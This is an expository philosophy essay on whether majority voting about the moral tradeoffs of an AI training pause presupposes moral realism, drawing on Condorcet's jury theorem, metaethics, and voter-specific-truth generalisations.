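# Does majority voting on the moral side of AI tradeoffs presuppose moral realism?

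## What a jury theorem says, and what a correct vote on a moral question would be

A jury theorem is a mathematical result that relates the chance that a majority is correct to the number of voters and how reliable each of them is. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first one in 1785. It shows that if every voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. Some defenders of democracy rest part of their case on this theorem, and more recently it has come up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). *Bridging Dependence* (2026), a paper on correlated voting, mentions work on whether an AI system could gain moral expertise by learning from a crowd's moral judgments, and on whether the people whom AI affects, rather than experts in ethics,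 should decide what values it follows. Those are votes about values, and a majority can be right about values only if questions about values have correct answers.

A ballot might ask one question: "Should training of much more powerful AI be paused until it is shown to be safe?" Voters mark yes or no, and the majority wins.

Part of that question is factual. It covers how likely continued training is to end in a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, how much a pause would lower that chance, and how much the delay would hold back new medicines and reduce people's income. These questions are hard, but few people doubt that they have answers. The other part is moral, and concerns how large a risk the benefits could justify. Suppose, purely for illustration, that everyone agreed that continuing meant a 2 percent chance of extinction and that pausing meant ten more years without a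 cure for several common cancers. Two voters could accept both figures and still vote differently, because one thinks no cure is worth a 2 percent chance of losing everyone, while the other thinks that people who are dying now have the stronger claim. Better forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. Even the word "safe", which looks technical, involves a moral judgment, because nobody can show that a risk is zero and someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

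### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Let *n* be the number of voters (an odd number, to rule out ties) and let *p* be each voter's competence, meaning the probability that the voter picks the correct option. The chance that the majority is correct is then

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. The factor $p^k$ is the probability that a given set of *k* voters are all right, $(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability that the rest are all wrong, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose the *k* voters. The sum runs over every *k* large enough to make a majority. With three voters of competence 0.55, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408, so the majority is right with probability 0.575. This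 is a small gain over a single voter, but it grows quickly as voters are added.

| Competence | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.84 | over 0.99 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 | nearly 0 |

If voters are independent and equally competent, their votes are like repeated tosses of one coin biased toward the correct answer. With 101 voters who each have a 0.55 probability of being right, the share of correct votes typically differs from 55 percent by about 5 percentage points, so it falls below half roughly one time in six. With 1,001 voters, the typical difference is only about 1.6 points, and the majority would be wrong only if the share fell about three times that far below 55 percent.

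The bottom row shows the reverse result. If competence is below one half, the same arithmetic makes a large majority almost certain to be wrong, and adding voters makes error more likely. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives a reason to think that such incompetence would not last, since a voter who discovered that she was usually wrong could reverse all her judgments and become usually right. A juror might discover this if new evidence cleared the people she had convicted, but it is much less obvious what would show a voter on the pause ballot that she had been wrong about how much risk the benefits can justify.

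The formula holds only under certain assumptions. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, list the classical ones: a choice between two options with an objectively correct answer, common interests, equal competence above one half, independent private information and sincere voting. Some of these can be relaxed. If competence varies between voters but the average stays above one half, the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right, although adding weak voters can lower reliability as the group grows. With more than two options and plurality voting, each voter need only be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. A bigger problem arises when one option is much broader than another. "Pause until it is shown to be safe" is one fairly specific policy, whereas "no" covers everything from strict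 licensing to an unrestricted race, and voters can easily fail to recognise a specific option as correct even when it is.

Independence is the most troublesome assumption. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other still read the same news and grow up with the same moral vocabulary. The standard repair is to assume only that, once we hold voters' shared influences fixed, we learn nothing about whether one voter is right from whether another is. This weaker assumption is believable, but it makes the competence assumption harder to defend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If we hold fixed a piece of misleading evidence, the voters who saw it are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. If everyone had read the same faulty estimate of the risk from AI, adding a million voters would mostly add people who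 make the same mistake. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for this by assuming only that voters face helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but their reliability levels off below certainty, at roughly the probability that the shared circumstances point toward the truth.

The sincerity condition requires each voter to choose the option she believes is correct. An engineer who thinks a pause is right but votes no to protect her job breaks this condition. Even a juror who wants only a correct verdict can break it. She may reason that her vote matters only if the other jurors are evenly split, take that imagined split as evidence of innocence, and vote to acquit a defendant she believes is guilty.

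The pause ballot combines a factual and a moral question in one vote, so a majority can get it wrong even when each voter is usually right about both questions. Suppose that a pause is correct if and only if the risk is high and the benefits cannot justify a risk that high. Suppose also that both conditions hold, and that a voter has a 0.7 chance of being right about each, with her errors on one unrelated to her errors on the other. If she votes yes only when she accepts both, she votes correctly with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 101 voters like her, voting independently, would reject the pause about 58 percent of the time. If the risk were low, the same voter would correctly vote no with probability 0.79, so her competence depends heavily on which answer is correct.

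An obvious remedy is to vote on the factual and moral parts separately and derive the result from the answers, but that result can contradict the majority's vote on the whole question. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example with three climate experts that is easily adapted to AI. One voter thinks that the risk from AI is high and that no benefit could justify a high risk, so she votes for the pause. Another agrees that the risk is high but thinks it worth running, and votes no. The third would never accept a high risk but believes the actual risk is low, and also votes no. Two out of three think the risk is high, two out of three think a high risk is unjustifiable, and two out of three reject the pause. Whether voting on the parts or on the whole is likelier to reach the truth depends, broadly, on which of them voters judge more reliably.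 That comparison already assumes that a voter can judge the moral part reliably.

### Where the correct option comes from

The formula turns *p*, the probability that a voter picks the correct option, into a probability that the group does, without specifying what makes an option correct. Formal models often add a variable, the "state of the world", to represent whatever settles this. In a trial, the state is the defendant's guilt or innocence, which makes "convict" or "acquit" the correct verdict. Many models omit even this distinction and treat the state as the correct option itself, written as 0 or 1. In the network model of Braha and de Aguiar, "correct" is the name of one of two states that a voter can be in, and the mathematics would be the same with any other pair of labels.

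The familiar examples have answers that somebody can check, which makes it easy to overlook how much this leaves out. Dietrich and List open with the statistician Francis Galton, who collected around 800 guesses at the weight of an ox at an English country fair. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Their list of the kinds of issue that their framework covers includes both the weight of an ox and the choice of a candidate for political office, with "Harris" and "Trump" as possible values. The notation fits both equally well, so one has to establish by other means whether there is a truth about the better candidate, as there is about the ox's weight.

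On the pause ballot, the factual part has a correct answer, even if nobody can check it yet. Either continued training would lead to catastrophe under given conditions or it would not, or there is some real probability that it would. There is no agreed account of what would make an answer to the moral part correct.

The wording of a ballot can obscure this further. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare several ways of asking British voters about membership of the European Union. Asking which outcome they "prefer" invites a preference, while asking which is "better", or "better for the UK", invites a judgment that could be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked what the country "should" do, and the pause ballot also asks what should happen. Whether there is a fact about either depends on how one reads "should" and on one's views in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims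 are and what, if anything, makes them true.

### Six positions in metaethics

A voter might accept the sentence "The benefits of much more powerful AI cannot justify a 2 percent risk of extinction." Philosophers disagree about what kind of mental state this acceptance is, and about whether the world contains anything for it to match.

Moral cognitivism is the view that a voter's moral judgment is a belief, which can be true or false in the way that a belief about the cost of a data centre can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines it as the denial of non-cognitivism, whose leading modern form is expressivism. According to an expressivist, the voter is expressing an attitude toward the gamble rather than describing it. The attitude might be disapproval or, in Allan Gibbard's later work, a state of mind close to a plan. Expressing an attitude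 differs from reporting it. If the voter says "I disapprove of this gamble", she is reporting her attitude, and the report would be false if she secretly approved. Booing the gamble expresses the same disapproval without reporting anything, and some expressivists think moral language works much like the boo. Others, following Simon Blackburn, have tried to explain why people may still reasonably treat moral judgments as true or false.

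A moral realist is a cognitivist who also holds that some moral judgments are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, wants or would agree to. On this view, if a 2 percent risk is unjustifiable, it was unjustifiable before anyone asked and would remain so even if all of humanity voted to go ahead.

Error theorists agree with realists that the voter is trying to state a moral fact, but think that she fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares them to atheists, who can grant that a believer who says "God loves you" is making a sincere claim about reality, but hold that nothing in reality makes it true. Similarly, error theorists think that the voter attributes a moral property to the gamble, and that no gamble has one. On their view, a neighbour who insists that the benefits do morally justify the risk is making the same kind of mistake.

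For this reason cognitivism does not entail realism. If cognitivism is true, votes on a moral question express beliefs, which are the kind of thing that can be correct, but this does not guarantee that any of them are correct or that there are moral facts for them to track. An error theorist accepts that voters have such beliefs and denies that there are moral facts. Similarly, a thousand astrologers voting on which planet governs jealousy would have genuine beliefs about the question, but their votes would not make it true that any planet does.

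Between realism and error theory are views on which moral truths exist but depend on us in some way. Constructivists hold that the outcome of some procedure or standpoint, actual or idealised, determines what is morally true. On this view, a 2 percent risk might be unjustifiable because people who had to choose a rule for such gambles under fair conditions would refuse to allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes Christine Korsgaard on how this differs from realism. Constructivists think moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for arriving at them, whereas realists think some procedures are correct because they track truths that already existed. *Moral Anti-Realism* gives an everyday example of a fact that depends on us. A diamond is made of carbon whatever people believe, but it is worth $1,000 only because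 of what people think it is worth. An individual can still know that price or get it wrong.

Finally, relativists hold that the truth of a moral judgment is relative to the moral standard of some person or group. The sentence about the 2 percent risk might be true by one society's standard and false by another's, in which case a worldwide ballot would need to specify whose standard to use. Relativism is compatible with realism, though many people treat them as opposites. For example, someone might believe that different castes have different duties, and that this is a fact about the universe whatever anyone thinks of it. Relativism does exclude absolutism, the view that moral truths are not relative to any person or group.

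### The argument that voting on morals presupposes realism

With these terms in place, the charge against using Condorcet's theorem on the moral part of the pause ballot is short:

1. A jury theorem applies to a question only if the question has a correct answer, fixed apart from the vote.
2. Moral questions have such answers only if moral realism is true.
3. So anyone who applies a jury theorem to a moral question presupposes moral realism.

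The conclusion follows from the two premises, and the first is widely accepted. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. If the vote itself made an option correct, the majority could never be wrong, and there would be no probability of error to calculate. Duncan Black, the economist who revived the theorem in 1958, dismissed the idea of an independent standard in elections, but even he did not dispute this premise.

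The second premise is the disputed one. The doubt behind it is widespread, even outside philosophy. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which studies voting in blockchain-based organisations, lists a single correct answer among the theorem's conditions. It accepts that technical questions plausibly meet this condition, but describes normative, political and moral elements as having no correct answer "at the level of reasoning alone". Someone who shares this view will think that only a realist can hold that a majority vote on a moral question tracks anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems takes the opposite side, arguing that any standard of correctness will do if it is independent of the voting process.

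Part of the disagreement can come from the word "realism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives a minimal definition, on which a realist need only hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. On this definition, the second premise is nearly a truism, since a correct answer to a moral question would presumably be a true moral claim. But the conclusion is then weak, because a constructivist would count as a realist too. A stronger definition also requires moral truths to be independent of what anyone thinks, wants or would agree to. On that definition, the conclusion is a serious objection to settling the ethics of AI by counting votes, but it is much harder to establish, because a defender of the second premise has to explain why a majority could not be right about a truth that depends on people, like the price of the diamond.

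## From Condorcet to Cohen: does a vote have a right answer? (1785 to 1986)

Condorcet's treatise of 1785 dealt with assemblies as well as courts, so he had to suppose that a vote on a policy could be right or wrong. According to Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), he asked when a majority decision was likely to be "true", which he defined by an ideal standard that ranks the options from best to worst. On the pause ballot, this standard would rank either pausing or continuing higher before anyone voted. It therefore supplies the correct option that the theorem requires, but it doesn't explain what makes one policy better than another.

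Condorcet was also less hopeful about real assemblies than the theorem's reputation suggests. He reasoned that a voter who does worse than a coin toss must be prejudiced, and that a very large assembly will contain many such voters. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) quotes his remedy, which was for an unenlightened people to vote directly only on matters of security, liberty and property, where personal interest can inform everyone, and otherwise to choose wiser representatives. Extinction is a matter of security, but wanting to survive does little to help voters estimate how dangerous continued training would be.

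Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that voters can be right or wrong about something else, the general will, which aims at a good that all citizens share. He wrote that when the people vote on a law, they are asked whether it conforms to the general will, not whether they approve of it. On his view, a citizen in the minority therefore learns that she was mistaken about what the general will required.

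Whether the outvoted citizen could be mistaken depends on what the general will is. Hatch, in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, finds two strands in Rousseau, one about a voting procedure and one about the common good, and notes that interpreters tend to treat one of them as basic. If the vote itself determines the general will, she was wrong only about how the vote would turn out. If the common good determines it, she may have misjudged something that was already true before the vote, but the majority may have misjudged it too.

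In 1988 the political scientists Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld combined the common-good reading with Condorcet's theorem. On their account, each citizen gives an opinion about an independent fact, and the theorem explains why the majority is usually right. They also used it to explain Rousseau's hostility to factions, since people who vote as a bloc count, in effect, as fewer voters. If nine independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.73. If five of them agree to all vote the way most of the five prefer, the probability drops to 0.68.

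This is doubtful as history, because Rousseau wrote 23 years before Condorcet published his theorem and did not share the confidence that the theorem is supposed to explain. Jeremy Waldron, in his part of the exchange in Estlund and colleagues, points to a passage where Rousseau wrote that the people always want the good but do not always see it, and proposed an almost superhuman lawgiver as the solution. David Estlund accepts the central comparison with Condorcet but thinks it misses the main trouble with factions, which is that their members answer a different question. If employees of AI companies vote on whether a pause would be good for their industry, while everyone else votes on whether it would be good for the country, adding up the ballots does not pool what voters know about either question. These objections did not much trouble Grofman and Feld, who agreed with their critics that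 the important question was what the public interest is and how institutions could serve it.

### Black's objection and its successors

By the twentieth century few people knew the theorem. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld, work on the accuracy of group judgments seemed to have stopped for more than a hundred years. Duncan Black, who ended that neglect, thought the theorem had no merit for elections, whatever its merits for juries.

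Black's objection, in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), contrasts trials with elections. When a judge declares a defendant guilty, we can conceive of a test that would show whether the judge was right, even if we may never be able to carry it out. It would have to establish whether the defendant did what the prosecution alleges. Black argued that we cannot even conceive of such a test for an election, so it has no clear meaning to speak of the probability that a voter's opinion is correct. If he was right, *p* in Condorcet's formula refers to nothing when the vote is an election, and the formula cannot be applied.

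The argument moves from the lack of a test to the lack of a meaning. That step needs a further premise, roughly that a claim has no definite meaning unless we can say what would count as checking it. Many philosophers held such a view in the middle of the twentieth century, but few do now. Without it, Black has shown only that we could not find out whether voters are right, which is compatible with there being something for them to be right about. (An expressivist could defend his conclusion differently, by denying that moral votes describe anything.)

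Whether the theorem applies depends on which of these he established. If the moral part of the pause ballot has no answer, no voter has any competence on it and the theorem does not apply. If it has an answer that nobody can check, the theorem applies, but the voters' competence, *p*, is unknown. With 10,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if *p* is 0.51 and wrong about 98 percent of the time if *p* is 0.49. Nobody could detect so small a difference without an answer key, so we would know that the majority was very probably right or very probably wrong, but not which.

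The philosopher James Hawthorne distinguishes the ontological problem (is there a public good?) from the epistemological one (can voters find it?), and thinks both can be overcome. On the first, he sees many plausible accounts of the public good, including those derived from Aristotle, Locke, Rousseau, Mill and Rawls. The difficulty is deciding which is the most plausible. This is only a partial reply to Black, because different accounts could favour different answers to the pause ballot, and choosing between them is itself a moral question.

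In 1984 Shapley and Grofman suggested a standard that would work even where there may be no correct choice. The "correct" choice is whatever an infinitely large electorate would be expected to choose by majority vote. This gives *p* a clear meaning. If 55 percent of that electorate would vote for a pause, then a pause is correct by definition, and a randomly chosen voter has competence 0.55. But the theorem then becomes a result about sampling. We can use it to estimate how well a panel of 101 randomly chosen citizens would represent public opinion, but it gives no reason to think that public opinion is right about how much risk is justifiable.

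In 1992 the political theorist David Miller went further than Black and denied that most questions a community faces have a correct answer. He allowed exceptions, such as scientific questions that arise when everyone agrees on the ends. Far more often, he thought, people make competing claims that cannot all be met, and no way of settling them is objectively right. His view fits the pause ballot rather well. Patients who need new medicines soon have one claim, people who would lose several decades of life in a catastrophe have another, and no policy fully satisfies both.

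Still, competition between claims does not show that every way of settling them is equally good. Two creditors may both have a valid claim on a bankrupt firm that cannot pay either in full, and it would still be wrong to give everything to the one with the better lawyer. Miller himself wanted citizens to discuss such conflicts and look for terms that all could regard as fair. If some terms are unfair whatever people say about them, then some answers are wrong, even if several are acceptable. A vote between a fair answer and an unfair one would then have a correct option, even though a vote between two acceptable answers would not. Applying Miller's objection to the pause ballot therefore requires showing that neither side's way of trading off risks and benefits is unfair, which is part of what the voters disagree about.

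Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, separates the two objections: there may be no independent standard of correct decisions, and if there is one, we may have no way of knowing that we have met it. Her evidence for the first is mainly that reasonable citizens disagree about justice. This seems weak, since reasonable forecasters also disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and few would infer that there is nothing to forecast. The second objection is stronger. Her example is the economist Bryan Caplan, who judged voters incompetent by comparing their views with a consensus of economists. Schwartzberg replies that economists themselves disagree about how to weigh the relevant values, so their views cannot be the standard for judging voters. Scoring the public against AI researchers would have the same problem on the moral part of the ballot, however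 much the researchers knew about the factual part.

Her alternative, which she calls judgment democracy, still treats votes as judgments but drops the standard that would make those judgments correct. Institutions should help citizens form careful views and then count those views equally. A coin toss would also treat the two sides equally, but it would ignore everyone's reasons. On this approach, a majority vote for a pause could have authority because the procedure respected every citizen as a judge, even though the result would not show that a pause was probably the right choice.

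### Riker and the reply of 1986

The political scientist William Riker attacked a different part of the case for majorities in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By "populism" he meant the view that voting reveals a popular will, which the government should carry out. He drew on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual rankings combine into a collective one, and especially on another of Condorcet's discoveries, that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

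Suppose three equal groups have to choose between a pause, licensing, and no limits on AI training. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers licensing, then no limits, then a pause, and the third prefers no limits, then a pause, then licensing. Two-thirds of voters prefer a pause to licensing, two-thirds prefer licensing to no limits, and two-thirds prefer no limits to a pause. Whichever policy wins, a majority prefers a particular alternative, and whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result. A yes-or-no ballot avoids this cycle only because someone has already decided which policies to leave out or group together under "no".

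Different voting rules can also produce different winners from the same opinions. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, gives an example that fits the same three policies. Of 100 voters, 51 rank a pause first, licensing second and no limits last. The other 49 all rank a pause last, with 35 putting licensing first and 14 putting no limits first. In head-to-head votes, a pause beats each rival by 51 to 49. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, licensing beats a pause by 135 points to 102. Riker concluded that results like these are too arbitrary to express any popular will. In his view, elections can only let voters remove officials, and even then there is no correct choice about whom to remove.

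The reply grew out of a 1985 conference at the California Institute of Technology, whose papers appeared in the journal *Ethics* the following year. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn argued that a populist can treat the vote as evidence of the popular will rather than as what creates it, and that this evidence can be imperfect or point to a range of options. They also allowed that there may be no popular will on some matters, and that a voting rule does little harm by settling those arbitrarily.

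Joshua Cohen, the discussant for Coleman's paper, agreed, and doubted any populist had held the view Riker attacked. A more reasonable populist treats majority voting the way most people treat a criminal trial, as a fallible way of finding something out. A jury may fail to reach a verdict, and two juries may reach opposite ones, but neither outcome shows there is no fact about who committed the crime. Similarly, a circle of majorities does not show there is no common good.

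But it may show that voting is a bad way to find one. Mackie points out that Riker could have granted that an independent standard exists and still denied that unstable votes would come close to it. Mackie thinks the better answer to Riker is empirical, because such circles are rare or trivial among the actual preferences of large electorates. Ingham (2013) observes that replies of this kind sometimes concede that Riker would have been right if the circles had been common.

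Cohen's contribution outlasted the quarrel with Riker because he set out what it means to treat a vote as a judgment that can be correct. His account, which Schwartzberg quotes, has three elements:

1. There is an independent standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good.
2. Votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, and not personal preferences between policies.
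3. People revise their beliefs, partly in light of the evidence that other people's beliefs provide about the correct answer.

This is close to Rousseau's picture, with a citizen who takes her defeat as evidence of a mistake. Condorcet's assumptions allow us to work out how strong that evidence is. Suppose that the two answers seemed equally likely before the vote, and that all the voters are independent and have the same competence *p*. If the majority wins by *m* votes, then

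$$\frac{P(\text{majority right})}{P(\text{majority wrong})}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{m}$$

Each vote for the majority's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so only the margin matters. With competence $p = 0.55$, a vote of 56 to 45 makes the majority right with probability 0.90, and the outvoted citizen has good reason to change her mind. A vote of 51 to 50 makes it right with probability only 0.55, and so would a vote of 501 to 500. If competence is 0.45 instead, a majority with a margin of 11 is probably wrong. So Rousseau went too far in saying that losing a vote proves one mistaken. How much losing should change her view depends on the margin and on voters' competence, which nobody has measured for moral questions.

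When a voter revises her view also matters. If she changes her mind after the count, the votes were still independent, but if she votes for whatever is ahead in an opinion poll, her ballot adds no evidence. Waldron argues that voters may persuade each other by argument before the vote without losing their independence, as long as nobody votes a certain way just because someone else does. Discussion can also raise voters' competence, though he admits it can entrench prejudice instead.

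Cohen thought the theorem would apply only if institutions encouraged public debate and spread information, and if citizens voted on their judgment of the common good even when it conflicted with their private interests. By the time he wrote the essay, he had begun to doubt that democracy was fundamentally about adding up opinions on an independent standard, and he soon turned to theories centred on public discussion.

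### Does Cohen's standard require realism?

Cohen's first element requires a standard that is independent of "current consensus and the outcomes of votes". A jury theorem needs such a standard, which allows even a near-unanimous majority to be wrong. This requirement does not presuppose moral realism, because a standard based on what people would agree to under ideal conditions might also satisfy it.

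His own standard seems to be one of the others. In a passage that Mackie quotes, Cohen characterises the general will by "an ideal procedure of deliberation or collective choice", and treats actual democratic decisions as imperfect evidence of how to achieve the general will's object. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) similarly interprets his theory as roughly the view that a consensus among ideal democratic agents constitutes what is right, which is a form of constructivism. Real voters are hurried, partial and badly informed, so they can easily reject what ideal agents would agree on. Their vote can therefore be wrong even if no moral fact is independent of all agreement.

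Cohen took the standard's content from the political philosopher John Rawls. It consists of equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and the principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. These principles would help with some choices about AI, such as who should share in the wealth it creates, but they do not directly settle how large a risk of extinction a society may run for the sake of earlier cures. An ideal procedure might settle that question, but we would have to specify the procedure in much more detail before we could say what answer the voters were supposed to find.

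A common good defined by the members' interests would require even fewer metaethical assumptions. On Waldron's reading of Rousseau, the general will aims at a good "that serves the individual interest of everyone". Whether a pause would do that depends on how it would affect people's lives and on what is good for each of them. An error theorist could accept such facts, at least if a person's interests are what she would want once she understood the consequences. Black's demand for a conceivable test also becomes easier to meet, since we can at least imagine comparing how everyone's life would go with and without the pause.

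But the vote then answers a narrower question. To get from "a pause would serve everyone's interests" to "there should be a pause", we need the moral claim that a society should do what serves everyone's interests. Most people would probably grant that claim when a policy really is good for everyone, but the vote doesn't support it.

There may also be no such policy. Estlund argues that however we define a person's interests, some sets of interests will have nothing in common. He draws on Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Suppose that a pause would delay a cancer treatment by ten years. A 75-year-old with that cancer may do better if training continues, even at a 2 percent risk of extinction, while a healthy 20-year-old may do better with a pause. If so,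 neither answer serves everyone, and the ballot has no correct option under a standard that requires a common interest. Estlund suggests that people whose interests diverge too far may not form a political community, in which case we should not expect them to have a common good. This would protect the idea of a common good, but it would not help anyone decide about the pause.

Grofman and Feld instead thought that the public interest could extend beyond people now alive, and cited Edmund Burke's description of society as a contract that includes the dead and the unborn. They also thought that people who shared some basic values could judge a system of rules without asking what they personally stood to gain. Either idea could give the pause ballot a right answer. For instance, if we count everyone who might be born in the coming centuries, avoiding extinction is likely to weigh far more heavily.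 But whether to count them is itself a moral question, and the members' interests cannot settle it, because we first have to decide who the members are.

Someone who wants to avoid that question could give up on a common interest and ask only what would be best for each voter. There may well be a fact about what is best for the patient and another about what is best for the 20-year-old. In 1986, the year of Cohen's essay, the political scientist Nicholas Miller showed how a majority vote could track such facts even when the voters' interests conflict.

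## Votes that track each voter's own values (1986 to 2016)

Condorcet's theorem assumes that the same option is correct for everyone. Nicholas Miller dropped this assumption in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (1986). He counted a vote as correct if it supports the option that serves the voter's own interests. The 75-year-old with cancer can then be right to vote for continued training while the healthy 20-year-old is right to vote for a pause. Either can also be wrong. The patient, for example, might be hoping for a treatment that more powerful AI would not bring closer.

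A voter-specific truth is a fact about which option is correct for one voter, given her own interests or values. These facts do not depend on the vote, so a jury theorem can apply to them.

In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman used such truths to explain what voters need to know. He starts from the idea that democracy is supposed to promote citizens' ends, as Baurmann and Brennan explain in *What Should the Voter Know* (2009). He imagines an election between two candidates, each of whom would bring about a different "outcome set", a combination of things voters care about, such as employment, crime and the state of the environment. The core question for each voter is which candidate would "produce a better outcome set from my point of view". If every voter knows the answer to that question and votes accordingly, majority rule guarantees that most citizens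 get the outcome set they prefer. If many but not all voters know the answer, that result can still be very likely.

Goldman's account is broader than one about interests because his voters' ends may be selfish or altruistic. A retired engineer might gain nothing personally from a pause, but pausing could still be correct by her values if she cares most about humanity's long future.

### The theorem

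List and Spiekermann (2016), in *The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth*, turned Goldman's thesis into a generalisation of Condorcet's theorem. They replaced the single truth that all voters try to track with one truth for each voter. The group still has a correct option, but only in a derivative sense, because it depends on what is correct for the members. In the simplest version, it is whichever option is correct for more of them. Goodin and Spiekermann returned to this standard, majoritarianism about correctness, in 2018.

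Suppose that there are two options and that one of them is correct for a share *m* of the voters, where *m* is more than one half. Every voter has the same competence *p*, which now means her probability of voting for the option that is correct for her. Suppose also that *p* is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent once we hold fixed which option is correct for whom. The expected share of votes for the majority's correct option is then

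$$s = mp+(1-m)(1-p)=\tfrac12+(2m-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here $mp$ covers majority members who vote correctly, and $(1-m)(1-p)$ covers minority members who vote for the majority's option by mistake. Since $m$ and $p$ are both above one half, $s$ is too. In a large enough electorate, the option that is correct for most voters will therefore almost certainly win. If $m$ is 1, the same option is correct for everyone and $s$ equals $p$, as in Condorcet's original theorem.

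Suppose that pausing is correct by the values of 60 percent of voters on the pause ballot, and that everyone has competence 0.6. On average, 36 percent of voters would support the pause correctly and 16 percent would support it by mistake, for a total of 52 percent. Nearly a third of its supporters would be voting against their own values, but the pause would still win with probability 0.90 among 1,001 voters and over 0.999 among 10,001.

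| Pausing is correct for | Competence of those voters | Competence of the rest | Expected vote for a pause | Chance it wins, 1,001 voters | Chance it wins, 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 56% | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 52% | 0.90 | over 0.999 |
| 51% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50.2% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 43% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

Disagreement about values makes the vote less reliable at any given level of competence. If one answer were correct for everyone, 101 voters with competence 0.6 would find it with probability 0.98. If one option is correct for 60% of voters and the other for 40%, the same number of voters pick the option that is correct for most of them only about two times in three. With a 51 to 49 split, even 10,001 voters do no better.

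### A minority that judges its own values better

The last row of the table drops the assumption of equal competence. Pausing is still correct for 60 percent of voters, but they now have competence 0.55, while the other 40 percent have competence 0.75. On average, the pause gets 33 percent of all votes from the first group and 10 percent from the second. With a total of about 43 percent, it almost certainly loses, although every voter is more likely than not to vote in line with her own values.

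Average competence in this example is 0.63, which is higher than in the example where the pause won. Goldman thought that the more core knowledge voters have, the better for democracy. That cannot be true in general if democratic success means that most citizens get what they prefer, because it matters who has the knowledge. Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, give the condition for the larger group to win in a very large electorate:

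$$p_{\text{majority}}>\tfrac12+\frac{\text{size of minority}}{\text{size of majority}}\left(p_{\text{minority}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

With a 60 to 40 split and a minority competence of 0.75, the majority needs a competence above about 0.67 to be likely to win. In practice, the minority could easily be the more competent group. Someone who works for an AI company, or who is waiting for a particular drug, may have a fairly clear idea of what continued training would do for her. People who would gain from a small reduction in the risk of extinction have to estimate that risk first, and many of them have probably never tried.

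The vote count alone would not reveal the problem. A 52 percent vote for a pause could come from the 60 to 40 electorate in which everyone has competence 0.6, or from one in which pausing is correct for only 40 percent of voters, if those voters have competence 0.8 and the rest have 0.67. To claim that the result reflects most people's values, someone would need separate evidence about how well each side understands what is at stake for it.

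Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that members of the larger group could protect themselves by pooling what they know. They would first hold a ballot among themselves, then all vote for the winner in the main election. If the 601 pause-favouring voters in an electorate of 1,001 did this, their first ballot would pick the pause with probability 0.99, and the pause would then get about 70 percent of the main vote on average. Often only some of them need to take part. In Goodin and Spiekermann's own example, a million people with competence 0.51 face 200,000 with competence 0.7. The larger group loses narrowly if everyone votes alone, but wins if a little over 6 percent of its members pool their votes.

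This reverses part of the earlier case against factions. A bloc wastes information when all voters are trying to find the same truth, but when the truth differs from voter to voter, a bloc of people with the same values can make the larger group more likely to get the outcome that is correct for it.

Voters have to know who shares their values, but people who are unsure what their values favour may be unsure of this too. Goodin and Spiekermann simulated a group of 21 against a group of 100 in which only the smaller group pooled its votes. With competences of 0.8 and 0.6, the smaller group did best when about 15 percent of people joined the wrong side, because it gained more voters from the larger group than it lost to it. A campaign for faster medical progress could similarly benefit from supporters who would favour a pause if they thought about it longer.

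A citizen who loses a vote also learns less from it than she would if there were one truth for everyone. The loss is evidence that she was mistaken only to the extent that her values resemble the majority's.

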